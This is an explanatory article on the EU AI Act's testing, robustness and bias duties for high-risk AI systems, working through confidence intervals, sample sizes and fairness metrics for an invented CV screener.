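# Statistical tests, robustness analyses and bias metrics for high-risk AI systems before deployment

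## What a high-risk AI system must show before deployment

High-risk AI systems are those that the European Union's AI Act subjects to strict requirements because of their uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring borrowers, reading medical scans or assessing suspects. Before such a system goes into use, its provider must show that it is accurate and robust enough for its purpose and free of unacceptable bias. Most of the evidence is statistical. Testers run the system on a set of cases, count the errors, and estimate how well the resulting error rate will hold for new cases.

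The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Most of them were due to start on 2 August 2026. In late July 2026, the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

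### Which systems count, and who answers for them

Under *Article 6* of the Act (European Commission online edition), a system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or its use. The product route covers AI that is itself a product under EU product-safety law, or a safety component of one, if that law requires a third-party check before sale. Diagnostic software usually qualifies this way, under the medical device regulations.

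Annex III, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and elections. The employment entry covers tools that "analyse and filter job applications". Credit scoring falls under essential services, with an exception for fraud detection. A provider may argue that a listed system is exempt because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. The provider must then document that assessment and register the system. Systems that profile people cannot use this exemption, and CV screeners almost always profile people. The Commission was due to publish guidelines with practical examples for borderline cases by February 2026, but in September its page on *General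 principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* still referred to a draft.

The Omnibus narrowed the product route somewhat. AI that only assists users, improves efficiency or automates a convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, which will get equivalent rules under its own regulation. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where existing product law protects people as well as the AI Act does. In those areas, it may limit the Act's requirements, including the testing duties. Makers of medical devices therefore do not yet know exactly which rules they will have to follow.

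Most of the duties fall on the provider. This is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, contains both definitions. If a software firm sells a CV screener to an employer, the firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that builds a screener for its own use is both, because "putting into service" includes first use by the organisation that made the system.

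### Who examines the evidence

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a high-risk system meets the requirements. The Act has two versions of it.

Under internal control, the provider assesses its own system, and no outside party has to see the test results before launch. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its design and development process matches that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking.

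The alternative involves a notified body, an outside organisation that a state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation, then continues to monitor the quality system.

Providers have little choice between internal control and assessment by a notified body. The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes internal control for seven of the eight listed areas. In the eighth, biometrics, a provider may use internal control only if it has applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself), according to the German testing and certification organisation VDE. Otherwise it needs a notified body, and a public supervisor fills that role for systems meant for police, immigration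 or asylum authorities. AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the relevant product law, and the assessor also checks the AI Act's requirements.

| System | Procedure | Who examines the evidence | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV screening, credit scoring, exam marking, most policing tools and other uses in Annex III, points 2 to 8 | Internal control | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
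| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1) | Internal control if the provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise outside assessment | The provider or a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | The product law's own procedure | Often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

A tool that decides who gets a job interview can reach the market on its provider's own assessment, while a tool that reads X-rays generally needs an outside assessment. The quality of the provider's tests matters more when no one else reviews them before the tool is released.

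### What providers must measure

Four parts of the Act call for measurement. The European Commission's *Article 9*, on risk management, does so most directly. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, providers must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. "Prior defined" means they cannot choose the pass mark after running the test. The Act does not define a probabilistic threshold. A sensible reading is a limit with a stated degree of certainty, such as an error rate below 22% with 95% confidence, though a provider could also read the phrase as a percentage with no confidence level.

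The same article sets the purpose of the tests. A provider must identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them as far as is technically feasible, and bring the remaining risk down to a level that "is judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who makes this judgment, but under internal control it is initially the provider. Providers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

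Under the European Commission's *Article 10*, providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm people's health or safety, damage their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and must take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must be "sufficiently representative" and have appropriate statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used. Providers should also compare the system's decisions across groups, because the technical file must include evidence about the decisions as well as the data.

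Comparing groups requires data on who belongs to each group, but data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin or health. The Omnibus moved the exception for bias testing into a new Article 4a. A provider may process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. The provider must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it after correcting the bias. The new article gives deployers a similar permission. It already applies, so providers can start testing for bias before the duties begin.

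The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and its chosen metrics in the instructions for use. Robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, while deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity. A legal analysis, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), treats both as resilience against disruptions of performance and warns that findings in machine-learning research may make the provisions hard to implement. If a system keeps learning in use, the provider must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs to later decisions.

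All of this goes into the technical file that Annex IV prescribes. The file must describe the validation and testing procedures and the data behind them, and give the metrics for accuracy, robustness and "potentially discriminatory impacts". Better Regulation's *Annex IV* (2024) also lists test logs, and test reports that the responsible persons have dated and signed. The file must also state the system's degree of accuracy for the specific groups on whom the provider intends it to be used, and explain why the chosen performance metrics are appropriate. Small and mid-sized companies may supply the same elements on a simplified form.

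None of these provisions sets a maximum error rate or a maximum gap between groups, and the Act does not name the metric a provider should use for either. Legislators had some reason for this, since an error rate that is tolerable in a tool for ranking CVs could be disastrous in one that reads scans for cancer. But it means that two providers with identical systems could run different tests, set different pass marks and both declare conformity.

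### Standards and start dates

European technical standards are supposed to fill much of this gap. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to a harmonised standard, authorities presume that a provider following the standard meets the requirements it covers. The standards are late, which was one of the EU's stated reasons for postponing the duties.

In *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC describe their new standard on quality management systems as the first in support of the Act. They adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission cited it, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. It covers how a provider organises its work but sets no limits on error rates. Drafts on risk management (prEN 18228), which deals with when a remaining risk is acceptable, and on bias (prEN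 18283), which includes requirements for testing, are out for comment. Accuracy and robustness have been separate projects since August 2026, numbered prEN 18229-4 and prEN 18229-5. A provider planning its tests in December 2026 therefore has a finished standard for its procedures but only drafts or projects for the measurements. The delay also means that providers of biometric systems cannot use internal control until standards or common specifications exist.

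A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Because of this loophole, a CV screener that goes on sale to private employers in November 2027 could stay in use for years without passing any of the tests above, as long as its provider does not significantly change its design. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), advises businesses to use the extra time to prepare, since the postponement does not materially reduce the work.

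The United States has no single counterpart to the European rules. In hiring, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 can make an employer liable for a selection tool that disproportionately screens out a protected group, unless the employer shows that the tool is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The employer has to show this only after a complaint, and the statute does not require anyone to file test results before launch. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, though applicants can still sue. New York City requires an independent bias audit before an employer uses certain automated hiring tools. The rules for medical devices are closer to the European model. For most diagnostic AI, the manufacturer must submit performance data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and show that the device is substantially equivalent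 to one already on the market or, for novel and riskier devices, provide reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective.

### An invented example and the statistics it needs

In this invented example, a company tests a CV screener before launch on 2,000 applicants, 1,600 from group A and 400 from group B. The screener either selects an applicant for interview or rejects the application. The example assumes that the company knows for certain which applicants are qualified. In practice, companies rely on recruiters' assessments or later job performance to judge this, and those judgments contain errors.

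| | Qualified, selected | Qualified, rejected | Unqualified, selected | Unqualified, rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 640 | 160 | 160 | 640 | 1,600 |
| Group B | 90 | 30 | 42 | 238 | 400 |
| Both | 730 | 190 | 202 | 878 | 2,000 |

Statisticians call this table of right and wrong decisions a confusion matrix, and nearly every accuracy or bias metric is a ratio of numbers in it. The screener rejected 190 qualified applicants and selected 202 unqualified ones. These 392 errors in 2,000 decisions give an error rate of 19.6%.

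The 2,000 applicants are a sample, but the company is interested in the whole target population, meaning the people, cases and conditions the screener is meant to handle, defined precisely enough to draw a random sample from. We assume that this sample is random and that the company used none of these applicants to train or adjust the tool. The second condition is also in the Act, which defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation, separate from training and tuning data.

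Another random sample of 2,000 would give a slightly different error rate. A confidence interval expresses how much the figure might move. It is a range computed from a sample by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. For a simple proportion *p* in a sample of size *n*, the usual approximation is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.196 and *n* = 2,000, the second term is 0.017, and the interval runs from 17.9% to 21.3%. If the company had promised an error rate of at most 20%, the measured 19.6% would meet that limit, but the interval would still include rates above it. Smaller samples give wider intervals. The screener rejected 30 of the 120 qualified applicants in group B, or 25%, and the interval for that rate runs from about 17% to 33%.

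Comparisons between groups usually start from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the groups do not differ in the population. The screener found 80% of the qualified applicants in group A and 75% of those in group B. The null hypothesis is that it would find the same share of both groups if the company could test everyone. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the null hypothesis were true. Pooling the groups (730 of 920 qualified applicants found, or 79.3%) gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which is the typical size of a chance fluctuation in the gap. The observed gap of 5 points is 1.26 times the standard error, and the p-value is about 0.21. This gap is not statistically significant by the common convention, which requires a p-value below 0.05.

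A p-value of 0.21 does not show that the screener treats the groups equally, nor does it mean there is a 21% probability that it does. A test can miss a difference that exists, and its power is the probability that it detects a real effect. If the screener truly found 80% of qualified applicants in group A and 75% in group B, a test with 800 qualified applicants from group A and 120 from group B would reach significance only about one time in four. If a provider reported "no significant difference" in its technical file based on these data, that result would mostly reflect having tested too few qualified applicants from group B.

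## Measuring error rates on a random sample

The company in the example can use its 392 errors in 2,000 applications to predict the screener's error rate on future applicants, because it drew those applications at random from the ones it expects to receive. It does not need to understand how the screener reaches its decisions. This makes random-sample testing attractive for machine-learned systems, which can have millions of parameters without anyone knowing what each one means.

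### Three conditions for a valid test

In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, a position paper written while the AI Act was still a draft, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) argue that measuring error rates on a random sample should be the core of every conformity assessment. They point out that training a large model is unpredictable. Slight changes to the settings can produce a very different model, and a model that handles several inputs correctly may still fail on another. They compare it to a knife that cuts broccoli and ripe watermelons but fails on one variety of apple. Because nobody can deduce such failures from the design, their frequency has to be measured.

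In their view, trust in a learned system depends on defining its target population, deriving a minimum performance from the risks, and testing the system on new, randomly sampled cases.

The definition can describe in words how someone could collect one random case at a time, as long as informed outsiders would all understand it the same way. For an X-ray tool, it would cover the type of machine and the positioning of patients. For the CV screener, "applications for office jobs" would be too vague, but a tester could sample from "all applications that reach our clients through their web forms, for office jobs in Germany, in German or English."

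The analyst should derive the minimum performance from the risk analysis. Classical engineering takes the likelihood of a fault as given, but Nessler and colleagues treat it as a target for learned systems. For example, the analyst decides how often a tool that screens applicants may reject a qualified one, and that limit becomes the pass mark. After training has ended, the tester draws independent cases from the defined population and counts the failures.

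Nessler and colleagues therefore reject two popular shortcuts, certifying systems on a fixed test set and requiring "representative" training data. Fixed test sets work well in research, where people want to compare methods on the same data. But once market access depends on a particular set, nobody can rule out that information about it will influence training. Representative training data does not guarantee a fair and accurate system, because training examples do not all affect the finished model equally, and some good training methods reweight them on purpose. Nessler and colleagues would let developers build their training data however they like, including with artificial examples, and judge only the resulting system.

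They are right that representative training data guarantees nothing. But calling rules on training data "at best futile" seems too strong, because a provider who checks the data can find a weakness that a test of 2,000 cases is too small to reveal. Doms also works for TÜV Austria, a certification company that could gain business from mandatory tests. The final Act requires thresholds to be set in advance, which covers part of what the paper proposed.

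### From a count of errors to a verdict

The interval for the error rate in the previous section relied on a normal approximation. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly, which gives the probability of each possible number of errors in *n* independent cases. If a test finds *x* errors, the upper limit *p*ᵤ is the error rate at which *x* or fewer errors would have a probability of only 2.5%:

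Σ (from *i* = 0 to *x*) C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ᵤ^*i* × (1 − *p*ᵤ)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.025

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* cases out of *n*. The lower limit is the rate at which *x* or more errors would have a probability of 2.5%. Statisticians call this interval exact because it contains the true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples, whatever the true rate is. For 392 errors in 2,000, it runs from 17.9% to 21.4%.

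Suppose the company set its tolerance, the largest error rate it will accept, at 20%, which lies inside this interval. Since only the upper side matters for a maximum, the company could put the whole 5% there, which gives a one-sided upper limit of 21.1%. That limit is still above 20%, so the company has not shown whether the screener meets the tolerance. With a tolerance of 22%, the screener would pass on the same data. To pass at 20% with 2,000 applicants, it could make at most 370 errors, or 18.5%.

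Under the certification scheme proposed in *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a public authority first sets an acceptable failure rate, and an AI system passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate does not exceed that limit. The paper treats the choice of this limit as a value judgment, like aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Under the AI Act, the provider usually makes this judgment itself.

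A rule like this also lets the provider calculate in advance how many cases it needs. If the tolerance were 20% and the screener's true error rate were 17%, the provider would need about 1,100 applicants for an 80% chance of passing. It would need about 2,400 at a true rate of 18%, and about 62,000 at 19.6%. The cost of testing, which Nessler and colleagues concede is large and often inevitable, is therefore highest for systems that barely meet the tolerance, and a provider can reduce it by improving the system.

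### When a test finds no failures

For serious faults, such as a screener losing an application altogether, a provider hopes to see no failures at all. A clean test does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

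For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*. If the screener processed all 2,000 applications without losing any, the company could say with 95% confidence that the screener loses fewer than 0.15% of applications, or with 99% confidence that it loses fewer than 0.23%. The same equation gives the number of trials needed for a chosen bound.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence | Failure-free trials for 99% confidence |
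|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A single failure makes the test considerably longer. *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with systems that learn to act by trial and error, calculates how many trials are needed to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%. The tester needs 45 trials if none fails, 77 if one does and 105 if two do. Testers have to choose the number of trials beforehand, because continuing after each failure until the bound is low enough gives them more chances to pass than the stated confidence allows. Some statistical methods let testers stop at any time, but the tests are somewhat longer.

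Rare harms are the most serious objection to relying on random samples. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that establishing a failure rate of at most one in a billion with 95% confidence would take about three billion failure-free runs. It proposes proving mathematically that a program works on most inputs and sampling only the rest. If proofs covered all but a thousandth of the cases, sampling would only need to establish a failure rate of at most one in a million among the rest, which takes about three million failure-free runs. Nessler and colleagues note that for learned models, such proofs exist only in special cases where someone can formally specify what the model should do.

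In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), who works at the research arm of the security firm APIsec, considers a test in which 520 prompts produce no harmful answer. This result is 0.77 times as likely if the harm rate is 0.1% as it is if the rate is 0.05%. A ratio of 1 would be no evidence at all, so the result does little to distinguish the two rates. The same test is quite informative at rates around 1%. Kaur concludes that for sufficiently rare harms, evaluators should demand other kinds of evidence instead of bigger benchmarks. The case for testing CV screeners on random samples still holds, because wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant is a common error and easy to count.

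### Samples that differ from the population

The mix of cases in a test can change the result even if the system and the scoring stay the same. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure 94% accuracy on average, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%. At Germany's actual ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the figure is 90.7%.

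Both testers could have reached 90.7% by weighting their results. This is the idea behind stratified sampling, in which the tester divides the population into parts (strata), draws a random sample from each, and combines the error rates according to each part's share of the population:

*p* = Σ *W*ₕ × *p*ₕ, with standard error √(Σ *W*ₕ² × *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)/*n*ₕ)

*W*ₕ is the population share of stratum *h*, *p*ₕ its measured error rate and *n*ₕ the number of cases tested. In the running example, group A makes up 80% of applicants and has an error rate of 20%, while group B makes up 20% and has an error rate of 18%. If the company had tested 1,000 people from each group and found the same rates, the raw average would be 19.0%, but the weighted average would still be 19.6%. The margin of error would grow from 1.7 to 2.0 percentage points for the whole population but shrink from 3.8 to 2.4 for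 group B.

Nessler and colleagues accept that testers may sample critical cases more often in this way, provided they adjust the calculation. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) includes stratified sampling in a four-step procedure. The evaluator agrees numerical limits with stakeholders, draws the sample with domain experts, calculates a confidence interval, and computes a capability index. This index comes from industrial quality control and measures the margin by which a result stays within its limits.

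Some populations are impossible to sample directly. The company cannot sample next year's applicants, so it has to use recent ones and assume that the next will be similar. A maker of obstacle detection for trains cannot list every situation on the tracks. Wiesbrock proposes to model such a setting with probabilities for the weather, the signals and the objects on the line, and to draw test cases from the model. This makes the assumptions visible, but the error rate is only as accurate as the probabilities entered. General chat assistants are even harder to test with random samples. According to Nessler and colleagues, testers can sample typical first prompts, but a random sample will not predict what happens when a user keeps rephrasing a request to get a particular answer.

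### Leakage, reuse and wrong labels

The exact interval accounts only for chance in drawing the sample. If information about the test cases reaches the training process, the measured error rate will probably be too low, and the calculation will not reveal it. This can happen by accident. For example, an applicant may have applied twice, with one application in the training data and the other in the test data. Medical datasets often contain several images of the same patient, so Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, suggest that it can be better to split such data by patient than by image.

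A random split can put closely related test items in both sets, and even a statistician looking for this problem can miss it at first. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) checked predictions from one set of mathematics problems against a separate set, dividing the problems at random within each difficulty level. But many problems were easier or harder versions of the same original question. In every split, at least 28 of the roughly 35 original questions in one set also appeared in the other. Qiu had to repeat the analysis with no original question shared between the sets to learn that the main result barely changed.

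One defence is to keep the test data away from developers. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an evaluation programme that does this, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Hidden data can still become less reliable as a test with repeated use, because developers learn something about it from each score.

Suppose the company tests 20 versions of its screener on the same 2,000 applicants and launches the best. If every version has a true error rate of exactly 20%, none is better than the tolerance, but each has a just under 5% chance of making 370 errors or fewer and passing by luck. If the versions erred independently, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 63%. Real versions of one tool share many errors, so the chance would be lower, but still well above the 5% that the company reports. The company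 can avoid this by choosing a version with one dataset and testing it once on a fresh sample. Nessler and colleagues also want a new test after updates, since any change to a model can make it worse.

A larger sample does not correct for wrong labels. If recruiters misjudged 5% of the 2,000 applicants, each of those 100 labels either made a correct decision look like an error or hid a real one. The true error rate in the sample could then be anywhere between 14.6% and 24.6%. If the recruiters' mistakes were unrelated to the screener's, the true rate would be about 16%, which is lower than the measured rate. But a screener trained on the same recruiters' decisions may have picked up their mistakes. It would then agree with the wrong labels, and the measured rate would be too low. The company could have several people independently judge a random part of the sample to see how often the labels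 are in doubt.

### Which errors count

So far, the company has counted all wrong decisions equally. It could just as well have applied its 20% tolerance to a narrower kind of error.

| What counts as an error | Count | Rate | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong decision | 392 of 2,000 | 19.6% | 17.9% to 21.4% |
| Rejecting a qualified applicant | 190 of 920 | 20.7% | 18.1% to 23.4% |
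| Selecting an unqualified applicant | 202 of 1,080 | 18.7% | 16.4% to 21.2% |
| Being unqualified, among those selected | 202 of 932 | 21.7% | 19.1% to 24.5% |

A provider that looked only at the measured rates could choose a definition that put the screener's rate below 20%. The upper limits of all four intervals are above 20%, so the screener would fail under every definition if the provider used those limits instead.

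Overall accuracy is especially misleading when one outcome is rare. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that always reporting "no melanoma" could be about as accurate. The CV screener would have a similar problem if only 5% of applicants were qualified. With its current true and false positive rates, it would be wrong in about 19% of cases, while a program that rejected everyone would be wrong in 5%. Only 18% of the people the screener selected would be qualified, compared with 78% in the original sample.

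Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that "accuracy" in the AI Act means how well a system performs its task, which is broader than the share of correct decisions. They describe the choice of metric as both technical and moral. The share of correct decisions counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm equally. A provider could give the missed case more weight, but it would then have to say how many false alarms one missed cancer is worth. Combined scores such as F1, which merges precision with the true positive rate, include a similar judgment that outsiders will find hard to identify. Reporting each error rate separately is more transparent, although the provider must then set a tolerance for each.

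The right tolerance also depends on what the system replaces. In the melanoma example, a tool that takes over check-ups from dermatologists should outperform them, while one that supports general practitioners could be useful with a higher error rate. For the screener, the obvious comparison is with the recruiters who would otherwise read the applications, so the company would need to measure their error rate too.

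The period over which a provider counts matters as much as the type of error. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, observe that the Act defines risk through the probability and severity of harm without specifying the event that the probability refers to. A harm can be very unlikely in a single interaction and very likely over a year. If *p* is the probability of harm per decision and the system makes *m* independent decisions a year, the probability of at least one harm is

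1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*

Suppose the screener loses one application in 10,000 and processes 50,000 a year. It then loses five a year on average, and the probability of losing at least one in a year is 99.3%. The test on 2,000 applications found no losses, but its upper bound of 0.15% is compatible with up to 75 lost applications a year.

Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which providers pick the interpretation that suits them. A provider could collect very little data, observe no harm and put the probability of harm at zero. Reporting an upper bound on the failure rate removes this incentive, because the bound rises when the provider tests less. For example, 20 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 14%. Gasiola and colleagues recommend giving estimates under several interpretations. The provider of a CV screener could report the figure per decision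 and per year with almost no extra work.

### Error bars for systems built on language models

A screener that uses a language model to read CVs may select an applicant on one run and reject the same application on the next. The company could run each of its 2,000 applications five times and average the results, but it would not have 10,000 independent cases. If σ_b² is the variance between applications, σ_w² the variance between runs on the same application, *n* the number of applications and *k* the number of runs, the variance of the average is

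σ_b²/*n* + σ_w²/(*nk*)

More runs reduce only the second term. If the screener always gave the same answer, the five runs would add nothing and the margin of error would remain 1.7 percentage points. Treating the results as 10,000 separate cases would wrongly give a margin of 0.8 percentage points.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A provider that wants to predict performance in use needs to estimate the latter, which has wider intervals because they include the chance involved in choosing the questions. The report applies mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each system, to results from 22 language models. Mixed models often give narrower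 intervals but require more assumptions. They can also separate variation in answers to the same question from variation between questions. In NIST's summary, a group of language models scored about 83% on both a task with simple tables and a task on logical fallacies. Their answers to the same question were more consistent in the table task, but their performance varied more between questions.

Test items often come in clusters, such as several questions about one text or several applications for one job. A system tends to get items in the same cluster right or wrong together, so each item adds less information than an independent one would. With *m* items per cluster and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance is multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. If the 2,000 applications came from 100 job adverts with 20 applicants each, a modest correlation of 0.05 would nearly double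 the variance. The sample would then give as much information as about 1,030 independent applications, and the interval would widen to roughly 17.2% to 22.0%.

Qiu measured how large this effect can be, using mathematics problems generated by a program from templates. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points over repeated draws. With 100 problems from only 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score just 51% of the time. The correlation within templates was extreme, at about 0.74, whereas for programming tasks from the same code repository it was typically below 0.04. For single-attempt scores, Qiu could largely correct the intervals by estimating the correlation from earlier data and widening them accordingly. Estimating it from the test itself worked less well, because 10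 templates give little information about how much templates differ.

Confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation, are too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred items, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They simulated tens of thousands of tests with known true success rates. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. The formula fails when a system makes no errors, because it then gives an error rate of exactly 0% with no uncertainty, even if the test had only 20 questions.

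Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which corrects the normal approximation, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. Both give an upper limit of about 16% for those 20 answers, compared with 17% for Clopper–Pearson. Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson too cautious, though a provider that has to prove its error rate is within a maximum may prefer that caution. At 2,000 cases, the methods give nearly the same interval. The bootstrap, which resamples the test data many times and records how much the result varies, also performed poorly on small samples. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* uses it for its intervals, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe it as the most common approach in machine learning. For small tests with clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave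 intervals of the right width.

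## Bias metrics and the limits on meeting them together

Bias metrics compare a system's decisions or errors across groups. The screener selects half the applicants in group A but only a third of those in group B. It decides wrongly on 20% of applicants in group A and 18% in group B, so a company that compared only error rates could conclude that group B gets slightly better treatment. The company has to decide which metrics matter most, because an imperfect screener usually cannot equalise all of them across groups at once.

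### What each metric compares

In the formulas below, S stands for selected, Q for qualified, U for unqualified and G for the group. The vertical bar means "among", so P(S | Q, G) is the share of a group's qualified applicants that the screener selects.

| Metric | Formula | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | P(S \| G) | 800/1,600 = 50% | 132/400 = 33% | 17 points |
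| True positive rate | P(S \| Q, G) | 640/800 = 80% | 90/120 = 75% | 5 points |
| False positive rate | P(S \| U, G) | 160/800 = 20% | 42/280 = 15% | 5 points |
| Precision | P(Q \| S, G) | 640/800 = 80% | 90/132 = 68% | 12 points |

The company can express the gap in selection rates as a difference of 17 percentage points or as a ratio, 33/50 = 0.66. These can give different impressions, because selection rates of 1% and 2% differ by only one percentage point but have a ratio of 0.5. Equal selection rates, also known as statistical or demographic parity, protect a group's interest in getting its share of interviews. The company can calculate them without judging who is qualified. But because the metric doesn't take qualifications into account, the company could also equalise the rates by picking applicants from group B at random.

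The true positive rate is what a qualified applicant cares about, because it is the chance that the screener will classify a qualified person from that group as qualified. But the 5-point gap between the groups may be due to chance.

Equal false positive rates protect different people in different uses. In policing, a false positive means the system flags an innocent person, so people wrongly under suspicion have an interest in equal rates. In hiring, a false positive gives an unqualified applicant an interview, so the higher rate in group A slightly helps its unqualified applicants and disadvantages anyone who could have had the interview instead.

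Precision matters to the people who rely on the system's output. If recruiters notice that 80% of the selected applicants from group A are qualified but only 68% of those from group B, they may discount the screener's recommendations for group B, which would hurt the qualified applicants it selects from that group.

Many screeners produce a score. Scores are calibrated across groups if people with the same score are equally likely to be qualified in each group, so that P(Q | score = *s*, A) = P(Q | score = *s*, B) for every score *s*. A stricter version also requires the score to equal that probability, so that 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 are qualified. Suppose the screener gave 0.8 to everyone it selects and 0.2 to everyone it rejects. These scores would be exactly right for group A, where 80% of the selected and 20% of the rejected applicants are qualified, but too high for group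 B, where the shares are 68% and 11%. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that uncalibrated scores give decision-makers an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group.

### Comparing applicants for the same job

A gap in selection rates can come from the jobs people apply for. Suppose the 2,000 applications were for two kinds of job:

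| Job | Group A: applied, selected | Group B: applied, selected | Selection rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 1,200, 720 | 130, 78 | 60% |
| Engineering | 400, 80 | 270, 54 | 20% |

The totals are the same as before, but the screener now selects both groups at the same rate for each job. The overall gap exists only because most of group B applied for the job with fewer interviews.

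Conditional demographic disparity measures what remains of a gap after such a split. For each stratum *i* (here, each job), the company subtracts group B's share of the selected applicants from its share of the rejected ones. It then averages the results, weighting each by the stratum's number of applicants *nᵢ*:

CDD = Σ (*nᵢ*/*n*) × (B's share of rejected in *i* − B's share of selected in *i*)

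Without the split, group B makes up 25.1% of rejected applicants and 14.2% of selected ones, a disparity of 10.9 percentage points. The split reduces this disparity to zero. Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed the metric for use under European discrimination law. In *It's complicated*, a study of the AI Act's rules on discrimination, Meding (2025) credits them with connecting algorithmic fairness to the case law of the European Court of Justice. Chouldechova (2017) notes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that the other metrics can also be computed within strata.

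The result depends heavily on the choice of strata. Splitting by job is reasonable if applicants chose the job themselves. If the company had steered group B towards engineering, the same split would hide the company's discrimination. Splitting by whether applicants have had career breaks could hide discrimination against parents.

Pooling can also conceal a gap. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* describes a study of a vendor that screens applicants for many employers. The researchers found no adverse impact, the US term for a suspiciously large gap in selection rates, when they pooled the vendor's recommendations, but they found it in many positions when they examined each one separately. The data covered 4 million applications to 156 employers, according to eWeek's *Stanford Study*. About one position in ten had adverse impact on Black applicants,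 and these positions affected 26% of Black applicants.

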